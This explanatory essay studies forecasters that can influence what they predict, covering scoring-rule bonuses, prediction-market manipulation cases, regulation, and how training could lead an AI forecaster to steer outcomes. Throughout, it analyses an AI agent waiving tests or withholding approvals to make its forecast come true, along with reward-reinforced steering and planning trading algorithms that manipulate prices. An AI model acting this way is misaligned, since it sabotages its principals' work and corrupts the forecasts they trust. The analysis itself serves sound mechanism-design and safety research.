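An agent is tempted to wreck a release over a wider range of probabilities before it reports than after. If it leaves the probability at q and reports q, its expected payoff is kq − q(1 − q). If it wrecks the release and reports 0%, its payoff is zero, so wrecking is better whenever q is below 1 − k.

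| Bonus k | After reporting, harm pays if the report was below | Before reporting, wrecking pays if the chance was below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | never | never |

With a bonus of 0.5, an agent that plans ahead can still gain by wrecking a release that has a 40% chance of shipping and then forecasting its failure. A manager who thinks only about the days after the forecast might miss this, because sabotage at that stage raises the agent's score only if its report was below 25%, and few reports are that low. At k = 1, an honest agent's expected score is q², so it gains from every increase in the chance of shipping. The same rule gave the forecaster in the two-plan example a reason to recommend the better plan.

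No finite bonus works for the log score. After a report of 1%, the agent gains 4.6 points if the release slips, and after a report of 0.1% it gains 6.9. If the manager refused forecasts below 1%, a bonus of 4.6 would be enough. But she could then no longer distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million, and distinguishing such risks is the main reason to prefer the log score.

The bonus is also large compared with the rewards for accuracy. If a release has a 70% chance, an agent that learns this and reports 70% instead of 50% improves its expected Brier score by 0.04, and the bonus is 25 times that. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay out an amount proportional to n times what a mechanism without this guarantee would pay.

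Suppose a company asks ten employees, one after another, to forecast whether a release will ship on time, and pays each for the improvement in the Brier score over the previous forecast. The total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many employees take part. If one employee lowers the forecast from 60% to 20%, she gains 0.32 if the release slips and loses 0.48 if it ships, so she is 0.80 better off if it slips. To offset this, the company has to pay her a bonus of at least 0.80 if the release ships. Any of the other nine might also be able to delay the release, so each of them needs a bonus too, and the total cost can grow with the number of employees even though they all forecast the same release.

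The bonus can be smaller if causing harm has a downside for the agent. Suppose the effort or the risk of getting caught in lowering the chance by ten percentage points is always at least as bad for the agent as losing 0.05 points. A bonus of 0.5 is then enough. Shi and colleagues extend their analysis to agents with restricted actions and find a wider range of acceptable rules, though the overpayment remains.

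They also allow for uncertainty about what the principal wants, which is a serious difficulty for the release. A bonus for shipping rewards the agent for waiving tests. If the software has a security hole, the manager may later wish the release had been delayed. Suppose she does not know on Monday which outcome she will prefer, and her payment formula can depend only on the forecast and on whether the release ships. To avoid rewarding harm either way, she would have to set the agent's stake to zero after every possible report, and no strictly proper rule allows that. She would have to tie the bonus to something that shows whether the release was good, such as the number of serious faults found in its first month, but the agent would then have an incentive to influence that number.

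### A worker who forecasts a task and controls its speed

*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies almost the same situation as the software release. A worker and a manager each know something about how long a task will take. The worker first shares information with the manager, who gives the company an estimate. The worker then does the task, at full speed or more slowly, and the company scores both of them on the estimate and the actual time.

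Bacon and colleagues want the scores to satisfy four conditions.

- **Information sharing.** The worker tells the manager honestly what he knows.
- **Reporting the mean.** The manager's best estimate is the expected time at full speed, given everything she knows.
- **Best effort.** The worker does best by finishing as soon as he can, whatever the estimate was.
- **Collusion-proofness.** The worker and manager cannot raise their combined score by agreeing to do anything else.

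The middle two are easy to satisfy. If e is the manager's estimate in days and t is the time the worker takes, the company could give the worker a score of 2e − t and the manager a constant minus (e − t)². The worker then loses a point for every day he takes, and the manager does best by giving her true expectation. But the worker gains from a high estimate, so he has a reason to hide good news. The two can also collude. If the manager pads her estimate and the worker takes exactly that long, both scores go up.

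To meet all four conditions, the company has to score both people for accuracy with a proper rule and make sure that delay always lowers the worker's score and the combined score. One family of rules that does this gives each of them

f(t) + 2cte − ce²,

where c is positive and f falls steeply enough that an extra day lowers the score for every permitted estimate. Suppose no task may take more than ten days. With c = 1 and a suitable f, the formula becomes

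(10 − t)² − (e − t)².

The first term rewards speed and the second penalises error. Their sum falls by 2(10 − e) points for each extra day, so the worker never gains by waiting if the estimate is below ten days.

Suppose a task is equally likely to take four or eight days at full speed. The table compares the results of honest work with those of two ways to improve the forecasting record.

| Conduct | Average squared error | Expected score for each person |
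|---|---|---|
| Estimate 6 days and work at full speed | 4 | 16 |
| Estimate 6 days and stretch the quick tasks to 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Estimate 9 days and always finish on day 9 | 0 | 1 |

A company that looked only at accuracy would rank the pair that always finishes on day 9 first and the honest pair last. The new rule reverses the order. Like the bonus of 1 for a successful release, its reward for the outcome the company wants outweighs any gain in accuracy from making things worse. Bacon and colleagues note that their result would follow from a generalised version of Shi and colleagues' theorem.

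The problem came from a scheme at IBM, which since 2009 had recorded a manager's prediction for each software task and the actual completion time on a "Blue Sheet". The company used these records to score workers and managers, and recognized the top scorers. According to Bacon and colleagues, several of whom worked at IBM, the scoring system satisfied none of the four conditions, and the data contained some evidence of collusion. They could not conclude much more, because employees had reported much of the data themselves. They planned to pilot a new system but had not yet done so.

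Bacon and colleagues' guarantee covers one task with one estimate. A worker who can divide his work into separately scored pieces has new ways to raise his total. When scores are never negative, he gains by splitting off independent subtasks because he collects more scores, even though none of the forecasts becomes more accurate. When scores can be negative, he may prefer to work slowly. Spending ten hours on a task that scores −2 is better for him than finishing it in one hour for −1 if he would spend the other nine hours on more tasks with negative scores. They suggest a fixed bonus for finishing a whole task, large enough to offset the negative scores.

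Revised forecasts cause a similar problem. If the company averages the scores of all the forecasts for a task, the pair can issue many forecasts just before the work is done, when they are almost certain of the date. If it allows forecasts only at fixed intervals, the worker may wait for the next one. Bacon and colleagues did not solve this problem. It matters more for an AI agent, which can produce a thousand forecasts with almost no effort.

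The model also assumes that a worker can't claim to have finished a task before it is complete, and that he can't go faster than his best effort. An agent that waives tests effectively breaks both assumptions, because it finishes early by lowering the standard for completion. A rule that rewards speed makes this more attractive.

### Acting to fit the forecast

Divergence scoring removes the first temptation because it penalises only the gap between the forecast and the true chance. An agent that honestly reports 50% can't improve its score by pushing the chance of the release to 95% or 5%.

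The second temptation remains in a different form. An agent that reports 70% gets full marks if the chance really is 70%, however that chance came about. An agent with complete control over the release can therefore get full marks without knowing anything about the software. It can report 30%, then use a random number to let the release ship with 30% probability.

In the example of the one-line repair, the agent had honestly reported 10%. Its divergence stays at zero if it leaves the fault alone, but becomes 0.49 if it makes the repair and raises the chance to 80%. The incentive to leave the fault is almost as strong as under the Brier score, where it is 0.56. Divergence scoring does limit interference, because the agent has no reason to push the chance past the number it reported. If the chance had risen to 60% after a report of 30%, a Brier-scored agent would gain by lowering it to zero,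 while an agent scored on divergence would stop at 30%.

An acting agent can also exploit the way the principal estimates the divergence. In the earlier example, with a 70% report for two similar releases, the estimate is 0.09 if both ship, −0.21 if one ships and 0.49 if neither does. Lower is better, so the agent does best when exactly one ships. If the first release ships, the agent improves its score by 0.30 by stopping the second. If the first slips, it improves its score by 0.70 by making sure the second ships. An agent that can always do this gets −0.21 each time, whereas a perfect forecaster who leaves the releases alone averages zero.

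Boeken and colleagues' estimator requires independent outcomes, and an agent that decides the second outcome after seeing the first makes them dependent. The agent gains less from this dependence when there is more data. With ten releases, an agent that arranges for exactly seven to ship gets an estimate of about −0.02.

Even a perfect measurement of divergence would not protect the manager's interests. As Boeken noted in the April talk, a correct forecast can still induce a harmful action, and a forecaster that can act may take that action itself.

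### Competing against a rival

Hudson's competitive rule subtracts the other forecasters' average score from each forecaster's own. It works only if all the forecasters know the true probability of the event. This condition can fail when an agent intends to push the release, because its rival may not know of that intention.

Suppose the release has a 50% chance of shipping. The agent plans to raise that to 80% and reports 80%, while its rival reports 50%. Under the Brier version of the rule, the agent scores −0.04 + 0.25 = 0.21 if the release ships and −0.64 + 0.25 = −0.39 if it slips. The difference, 0.60, is the agent's stake in the release shipping, and it would be the same with no rival. In general, the stake is twice the difference between the two forecasts, so it would be zero if the rival also said 80% and 1.20 if the rival said 20%.

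The competition thus changes the agent's reward, so that influence earns nothing if the rival fully expects it. The agent's expected gain from the plan is 0.09, the square of the 30-point gap between the chance after its push and the chance the rival expected. If it moved the chance to 95% or to 5%, its expected gain would be 0.45², or about 0.20.

A rival who foresees the push to 80% also reports 80%, and the agent's gain disappears. But the agent may then do better by leaving the chance of release at 50% and reporting 50%, which gains it 0.09 because the rival wrongly reported 80%. Because the rival has to predict what the agent will do, the agent gains by being hard to predict.

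If the agent can move the chance of the release anywhere between 5% and 95%, its best strategy is to pick one end at random, move the chance there and forecast that probability. Even a rival that knows all this can't do better than forecast 50%, because it doesn't know which end the agent picked. The agent's expected gain is about 0.20 each time. Agent S behaved this way in the earlier example, so competition against a well-informed rival can make S's behavior optimal.

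Letting the rival see the agent's forecast first would solve this problem, because the rival could copy the agent's number. Both scores would then stay at zero, and neither would have a stake in the outcome. But the agent would also earn nothing for finding out how the release was going to turn out.

The problem is worse if both forecasters can act. Their scores always add up to zero, so whatever one gains from a successful release, the other loses. Whenever their forecasts differ, one of them scores better if the release fails. After forecasts of 80% and 50%, for example, the agent that forecast 80% has a reason to waive tests, and the other has an equally strong reason to withhold approvals.

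Readers of an online post about the method raised this issue with Hudson. One asked whether a forecaster might try to make the world less predictable to hurt its competitors. Hudson answered that this would hurt all the forecasters equally, so it would cancel out, just as greater predictability does. The reader then gave the example of an election that everyone expects Bob to win, where one forecaster could predict a win for Alice and bribe Bob to drop out. Hudson agreed that forecasters with other means of influence could use them to make their own predictions more accurate, but argued that predictive models can by default only make predictions.

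That defence is sound for a model that only returns a number, but it does not help a company whose forecaster already runs the project. Such a company could pay both forecasters a bonus when the release ships. The stake would then be k plus twice the difference between the forecasts. That difference can be as low as −100 percentage points, so k must be at least 2. This is double the bonus a single forecaster needs, and the company has to pay it to both forecasters. It must also decide in advance which outcome it wants, which the competitive rule was meant to make unnecessary.

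A bonus of the right size makes the agent's influence harmless to a manager who has correctly described what she wants, but it does not measure that influence. With a bonus of 1, an agent whose releases have a 95% chance of success through its ordinary work expects a score of about 0.90 per release, and so does an agent that raises the chance from 50% to 95%. The manager may welcome the second agent's 45-percentage-point increase, but she cannot tell from its score whether to trust its forecast of when a supplier will deliver a part, which it cannot affect.

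## Inside knowledge and outcome manipulation in prediction markets

People already forecast for money in prediction markets, and some of them can also decide how the events turn out. An event contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on Friday's release costs 40 cents, the price implies a chance of about 40%. A trader who believes the chance is 70% can buy 1,000 contracts for $400 and expect to collect $700 on average.

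She then has $1,000 riding on the release. Unlike a forecaster with a Brier score, she sets her own stake by choosing how many contracts to buy. She can also bet that the release will slip. Every contract has someone on the other side, so someone always profits if the release slips, and the company cannot remove that incentive with a bonus for shipping.

People close to the release could profit in four ways. An engineer who learns that a supplier has withdrawn a licence can use this *inside knowledge* to bet against the release before the news gets out. A manager can *move the price* by falsely announcing that the release is on schedule, then sell her contracts to people who believe her. The agent in charge can *change the event* by waiving tests or withholding approvals. Whoever settles the contract can *change the ruling*, for example by counting a version sent to ten test customers as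 a release.

The engineer relies on foreknowledge and the agent on influence. Someone can also make money from a false announcement or a dishonest ruling without affecting the software.

### How hard traders push

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company that opens a market on whether a project will meet its deadline. The traders, all employees, start with different opinions, receive some private information, and can each raise or lower the project's chances. Each further change costs a trader more than the last.

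A push multiplies the odds of success, so it adds an amount m to their logarithm. In equilibrium, people who bet on success help the project and people who bet on failure harm it. A trader keeps pushing until the cost of a little more equals

(π − p)/A,

where π is the probability she gives to success, p is the price and A measures her dislike of risk. (A negative value means that she pushes downwards.) The more she disagrees with the price, the more contracts she holds and the harder she pushes.

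Suppose two equally cautious traders have finished pushing, and one now gives the project a 50% chance while the other gives it about 6%. The model averages the logarithms of their odds, and odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 16 average to 1 to 4, so the price is 20%. The optimist's belief is 30 points above the price and the pessimist's is 14 points below it. If A is 1 and the marginal cost of pushing is m, the optimist adds 0.30 to the log-odds and the pessimist subtracts 0.14. The pessimist's effort cancels almost half of the optimist's, and the remainder raises the price from 17.6% to 20%.

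Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that two such traders always push the price towards 50% on balance, but never past it. A given change in the odds changes a probability most when it is near 50%, so the trader whose belief is closer to 50% has more to gain from pushing. By contrast, a forecaster that can act and is scored by the Brier rule gains by moving the event's probability away from 50%.

In this model, the price correctly combines the traders' information with the effects of their manipulation. It predicts what will happen to the project with the market open, which may differ from what would have happened without the market. An executive who sees a price of 20% cannot tell that 2.4 points came from the traders' efforts. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect the price to be biased as well under other assumptions about how people treat risk. They assume that everyone knows the others can manipulate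 the project, which leaves out a saboteur who hides that power while buying.

### Traders who decide the result together

Traders have much more power in Chakraborty and Das (2014), *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*. Alice and Bob each have some private evidence and cast a public vote of yes or no. A contract pays the average vote, so it is worth $1 after two yes votes, 50 cents after a split and nothing after two no votes. Alice trades first. Bob may trade after her, but if he doesn't, he votes according to his evidence.

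The price starts at 50%, and each trader earns the amount by which their price scores better than the previous one. Under the Brier score, Alice does best to vote yes once she has raised the price. Bob can then vote yes and move the price to 100%, or vote no and move it back to 50%. Either forecast will be exactly right, so he chooses the one further from Alice's price.

| Alice's price | Bob's best vote | Contract pays | Alice's gain | Bob's gain |
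|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | $1.00 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 75% | Yes | $1.00 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 80% | No | $0.50 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

If Alice expects Bob to trade and thinks his evidence more likely points to yes, she moves the price to 75%, the highest at which he will still vote with her. Both vote yes and the market ends at 100%, a perfect forecast. But Bob's vote does not depend on his evidence, and Alice's price reflects only which way she thinks that evidence points. Chakraborty and Das call this equilibrium collusive, although Alice and Bob never need to talk to each other.

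Alice behaves differently if Bob probably won't trade. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that his evidence favours yes. If the chance that he trades is below about 4.6%, she sets the price at her honest expectation of the result, which is about 87% when that chance is 2%. Others may be able to work out her evidence from this price. But her own vote still follows her bet, so she is honestly forecasting a result that she half controls.

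According to Chakraborty and Das's *Trading on a Rigged Game* (2016), prices reveal information when some of the people who decide the outcome are unlikely to trade. When all of them are likely to trade, traders coordinate in a way that makes prices uninformative. A company that let everyone with control over a release bet on it would therefore risk getting accurate prices that contain little information about the software.

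### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out words that people had bet would be said on it. He could settle those bets in a few seconds, whether or not he had bet on them.

Former congressman George Santos bet on whether he himself would attend the president's State of the Union address in February 2026, in a market run by Kalshi. According to Fortune (2026), he first bet that he would go and made about $3,500. Gizmodo reported that he pushed the odds to nearly 75% the night before the speech by publicly confirming that he was going. At that price, a contract that paid $1 if he stayed away cost about 25 cents. Santos also bet that he would not attend, and during the speech he posted that he was watching it on an airport television.

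The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, settled with Santos in July. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) calls this the agency's first enforcement action for manipulating a prediction market. Santos had to give up $17,570 in profits and pay a $17,500 penalty, according to Gaming Intelligence, and he may not trade for three years. He did not admit the agency's findings. Kalshi later banned him for life and fined him $71,356, according to WNYC's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. The fine is exactly four times the $17,839 profit reported in Neumeister's *‘I bet on myself. Literally’* (2026).

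The CFTC found that Santos controlled the event and misled other traders about it. Its findings do not establish whether he would have attended the speech without the market. If he had always meant to stay away, his bet did not change the outcome, and he made money by deceiving people about his plans. If he skipped the speech to win his bet, he changed the outcome. His trades and posts would look the same in both cases.

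Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026) describes an earlier Kalshi case, in which a political candidate appeared to trade on his own candidacy in videos from May 2025. Kalshi's compliance staff contacted him the same day. Such a bet would give a candidate another reason to campaign or, if he bet on his own defeat, a financial reason to lose.

Other cases involve only inside knowledge. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They say he made $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty.

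### Searching for insiders among winning bets

Polymarket's international platform records every trade on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow the bets of each account, or wallet, without knowing who owns it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 *longshots* (bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less) by 12,355 wallets. It identified 556 wallets, which it called Orcas, that bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their longshots. The 152 Orcas active in military markets had together won more than $8 million.

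The group's press release, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, adds that more than half of the Orcas made their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account. This haste suggests that many joined to use something they knew. The Orcas' average return was 132%, while large traders and automated wallets lost 1% to 2%.

The success rate is weaker evidence because the group used it to define Orcas. A wallet that makes four fairly priced bets at 35 cents has a 13% chance of winning at least three, so among thousands of wallets, some will look like Orcas by luck. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, an earlier report by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, offers a better test because it does not select for winners. In military markets, 52% of all longshot bets won, although their prices implied at most 35%. This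 figure is less conclusive if many of the bets depend on the same event, as they may, because those bets would win or lose together.

The profile also misses people such as the soldier charged over the Maduro bets, who is not among the 152 military Orcas because he built up his position more slowly. More importantly for the question of influence, an official who helped decide on a military strike and a clerk who only read the order could place identical bets. Identifying the wallet's owner might show which of them placed the bet, but the money often leads to a company that pools thousands of customers' funds. Identifying the customer then takes a subpoena, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective.

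Automated traders complicate the search further. The group classified 760 wallets as Bots, meaning they appeared at least partly automated. Around major military events, Bots and large traders tended to bet after the Orcas and on the same side. A program that copies an insider's bets can profit without inside information or any influence on the event, so a well-timed bet does not show that the bettor had either.

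The blockchain does not record whether a language model, a simple script or a person chose a trade, so these data provide little evidence about AI agents as traders. More direct evidence comes from tests such as Prediction Arena, where the models lost money and could not influence the events.

### Price moves that reverse after settlement

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for traders who change the reading that settles a contract. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. Someone who held the contract could buy Bitcoin just before the window ended, raise the price to at least its starting level and collect the $1. Polymarket took the price from a service that combined prices from many exchanges, but those prices stay so close together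 that buying on the largest exchange, Binance, could be enough.

Trading on real news about Bitcoin should change its price lastingly, whereas the effect of trading without news should fade. After the contract's launch, the net flow of orders on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the bet was close to even as in the rest. Within ten seconds of settlement, about a quarter of the final price move reversed in the near-even windows and about a tenth in the others.

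Dai and colleagues then flagged the tenth of windows (1,613) with the largest final burst of orders relative to the usual flow in the same window. In the other windows, a side with at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the end lost 1% of the time. Such a side lost 34% of the time when a flagged burst went against it.

They identified 821 of about 243,000 wallets as likely manipulators. These wallets made $8.2 million in the flagged windows over about two months and roughly broke even in the other windows. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the flagged windows.

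A dealer who had sold the contracts might also buy Bitcoin late, to protect herself against a loss. Dai and colleagues reject this explanation for two reasons. When one side is almost certain to win, small movements in Bitcoin's price hardly change the contract's value, so the dealer has little need for protection. When she does need it, she would normally buy Bitcoin gradually as she sells contracts instead of waiting for the last ten seconds.

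The study still cannot show who pushed the price. Its Binance data do not identify traders, so the researchers could not match a burst of buying to the wallet that gained from it. They chose the wallets partly by profit, requiring at least $2,000 across five or more flagged windows. That rule can include lucky traders and miss manipulators who lost money. The cut-off for flagging windows is also a convention, and would have flagged a tenth of them even in an honest market. Since most of the average price move did not reverse, some of the late orders probably reflected news.

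A change in Polymarket's rules provided stronger evidence. In August 2026, weeks after the study first appeared in the press, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price for ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as far as before. The bursts largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer helped the underdog win.

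In flagged windows, 921 wallets made $7.4 million during the 79 days before the change and $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. The drop in profits alone proves little, because traders chosen for past luck should also do worse later, but luck does not explain why the bursts faded at the same time. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, something else that changed in August could be responsible, though a separate comparison supports the same conclusion. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled on a single price like the original five-minute one, had shown a rise in late orders of only about 7% and no detectable reversal. Over a longer window, Bitcoin has more time to move too far from the line for one push to matter.

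Both remedies work against someone who can move a price briefly. They would not have stopped Santos, whose absence from the speech was real, and they would not stop an agent that delays a release.

### American rules in late 2026

American law allows some trading on inside knowledge. The CFTC's main anti-fraud rule prohibits intentional or reckless manipulation and deceit (Foley & Lardner, 2026). It does not expressly prohibit insider trading, because informed traders have always helped futures markets find the right price (JD Supra, *Prediction Market Surveillance*). Separately from the ban on fraud and manipulation, it is illegal to misuse confidential information in breach of a duty to its source (Dechert, *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*). The agency's enforcement director has promised to bring insider cases only against people who tip others or trade with misappropriated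 information (DeFi Rate, *CFTC Leaders Set Enforcement Priorities, Press Exchanges on Insider Trading and Manipulation*).

The charge against the soldier fits this test. Santos's case is different because the information was about his own plans, and he had not taken it from anyone. The CFTC relied instead on his misleading statements and omissions. It is less clear how the agency would treat someone who makes no public statement, bets against his own attendance and stays at home.

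Kalshi's rules do cover that person. Fortune reports that the rules bar people from trading on contracts they can influence. The exchange therefore doesn't have to work out what a trader would have done without the bet. But the rule also excludes some of the best-informed forecasters because, as Chakraborty and Das point out, a trader's power over an event sometimes gives her better information about it.

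The CFTC also limits which contracts exchanges may offer. Under principles summarised by Greenberg Traurig, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and it must work to prevent manipulation and disruptions in settlement. In guidance quoted by InGame, CFTC staff's examples of risky contracts include bets on an injury to one player or a decision by a referee.

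In September 2026, CFTC staff addressed "mention markets", which *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts* (2026) defines as bets on whether someone will say certain words, attend an event or interact with another person. This definition covers both Armstrong's words and Santos's attendance. *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the staff presume such contracts are open to manipulation and expect exchanges to make a stronger case before listing them.

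On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a rule about the subjects of event contracts. According to Gayed (2026) in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, it covers contracts whose settlement depends on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct. The agency will review whether each of these contracts is against the public interest rather than ban them automatically. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. A bet on a software release falls outside those categories, so the general rules against manipulation would matter more for it.

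A separate rule will also require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting starting on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Such data could show that someone betting on a release also works on it, but not whether she waived a test to win her bet. The Orcas traded on Polymarket's global platform, which does not require customers to identify themselves, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective.

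## How training can lead an AI forecaster to steer outcomes

An AI forecaster may learn to steer outcomes simply because doing so improved its score in training. Developers use measures such as the Brier score to decide which behaviour to reinforce. Steering can be reinforced this way even though the system has no use for the score itself, whereas a person who bets against a release and then delays it wants the money.

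### Past events and live events

Developers can train a forecaster on questions whose answers are already public. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such projects. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 settled Polymarket questions, and Jeen and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 historical questions. Both projects used the Brier score as the reward and collected the model's background information in advance. A model trained this way cannot increase its reward by influencing the events it forecasts, because they are already over.

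The forecasts can still be unsafe to act on. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a medical model that predicted that asthma patients had a low risk from pneumonia. Their risk was low because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had relied on the forecast and treated them less aggressively, the forecast would have become false.

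FutureWorld trains language models on live events. At 20:00 each day, it assembles 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve by the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. A model attempts each question four separate times, searching the web at least once per attempt before giving a probability. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, computes the Brier scores and updates the model. Han and colleagues trained three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters this way for eight days. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved on a common set of 500 test questions.

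The reward would favour influence, but the agent has no means of exerting any. Its only tool is a Google search, which can't change the temperature in Dallas. (It can find the odds on prediction markets, which Han and colleagues did not block, so some of the improvement may come from learning to look up other people's forecasts.)

Suppose a company added the release agent's tools to the same training loop. In one of the four attempts, the agent happens to waive the tests, which raises the chance of shipping from 50% to 95%, and it reports 95%. In the other three it reports 50%. All four attempts concern the same real release, so the attempt that waived the tests has an expected Brier loss of 0.0475 and the others have a loss of 0.25. FutureWorld's training method, GRPO, compares the attempts at each question and makes everything the model did in the better ones more likely, including, in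 this case, waiving the tests. The agent doesn't have to plan this or understand why it worked. If the company instead replayed an old release that had a 50% chance of shipping, waiving the tests would change nothing, and reporting 95% would have an expected loss of 0.4525.

Some developers leave outcomes out of training altogether. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a second model, which had no access to the outcomes, to grade how well the forecaster searched, weighed evidence and revised its probabilities. They did this because outcomes arrive slowly and often reward lucky guesses, but it also means the forecaster can't improve its reward by changing an event.

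Reinforcement on live outcomes is the most direct route to steering. Hudson lists four ways steering could arise even if nobody deliberately trains a forecaster on the effects of its own forecasts. The model may search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets may select the systems with the best records. A model trained on history may behave differently once it can affect events. Developers may also build powerful models without gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error.

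### The Predict-O-Matic

A network may learn to search for good answers even if nobody programmed it to. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls it *mesa-optimization* when a trained model is itself an optimizer. In the bank-run example, a forecaster of this kind would compare the expected loss of every possible report and publish 100%, because that report has the lowest.

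Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a short story about a start-up building a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out that once everyone uses the machine, its predictions will shape events. If it predicts that stocks will rise, they will rise. Several predictions could each come true if the machine made them, so it needs some way to choose one. A machine that searched for the smallest error would pick the most predictable future, whether or not anyone wanted it.

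Two days later, John Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that the machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. In his view, learning algorithms are "dualists" because they model the world as separate from themselves, so nothing would lead the machine to model the effects of its own answer.

The newspaper's retrained AI supports this objection, because its training treated outcomes as given and never rewarded it for making them easier to predict. Such training also doesn't reward an AI for making next week's questions easier, so a predictor that learns one step at a time seems to have no reason to plan ahead.

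Self-fulfilling forecasts can still emerge without planning, as they did when retraining raised the bank-run forecast from 70% to 90%. An AI forecaster might start making them sooner if it learns that forecasts published under its name tend to come true. In both cases it has a large influence on events, but it isn't steering them, because it never chose a forecast to improve its score.

### Trading algorithms that plan ahead

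Some trading algorithms plan, and experiments in simulated markets have compared them with algorithms that don't. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji study a market with a few well-informed speculators and other investors who buy when the price has been rising. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes the results when Q-learning algorithms played the speculators. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table of the expected payoff from each action in each situation and corrects it by trial and error. A reactive version responds only to past results, while a planning version also anticipates how events will develop.

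When the asset's true value rose, the planning speculators bought together and pushed the price above that value. They then sold to the trend-following investors, and the price came back down. They did this without communicating. The reactive speculators did not do this, although in a related experiment they learned to collude by trading less aggressively, which raised their profits.

These algorithms were maximising profit, but a forecaster whose score depends on events it can change has a similar incentive to plan. Goldstein argues that the results are credible for real markets because the algorithms can't distinguish a laboratory from the real world. That addresses the common worry that subjects behave differently in experiments, but the simulated trend-followers may still react differently from real investors.

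### Selection between learners

A learner that doesn't plan may still come to make its own task easier if its developers keep whichever learners score best. Krueger and colleagues built small tests for this. They distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learner responds to. An incentive may stay *hidden* under one training method and be *revealed* by another, even if the score is the same.

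In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no randomness in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made such predictions.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners now often predicted more than 0.5. Learners that happened to have made the next round easier had smaller errors at selection, so the method copied them even if no learner looked ahead.

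The second test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous choice. The table gives its reward in each round.

| Previous choice | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should have learned to defect. It did under ordinary training, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated.

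This happened even when the method selected learners after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward tends to be higher. Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last choice, it mostly recorded the rewards for defecting after defecting (−0.5) and cooperating after cooperating (0), which obscured the immediate gain from defecting. An algorithm set to ignore the future therefore does not always do so.

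Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that tries to predict which articles its users will click. Users become more interested in the topics it shows them, and more or less loyal depending on how much they like the top article. The site can raise its accuracy by learning what users like, by changing what they like, or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it, using the same random seeds. The selection in population-based training raised accuracy sooner and changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. A more accurate site might change its users more just by showing them what they like, so the researchers also compared sites at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the sites trained with selection changed their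 users more, but below that level they changed them less. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so we can't use it to estimate how much real news sites change their users. But it suggests that selection can increase the effect, at least among fairly accurate systems.

One possible remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner made a sacrifice, the next got the benefit. In the two small tests, this reduced the behaviour nearly to its level under ordinary training, although populations of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time when selection happened every round. The remedy did not work well for the news site.

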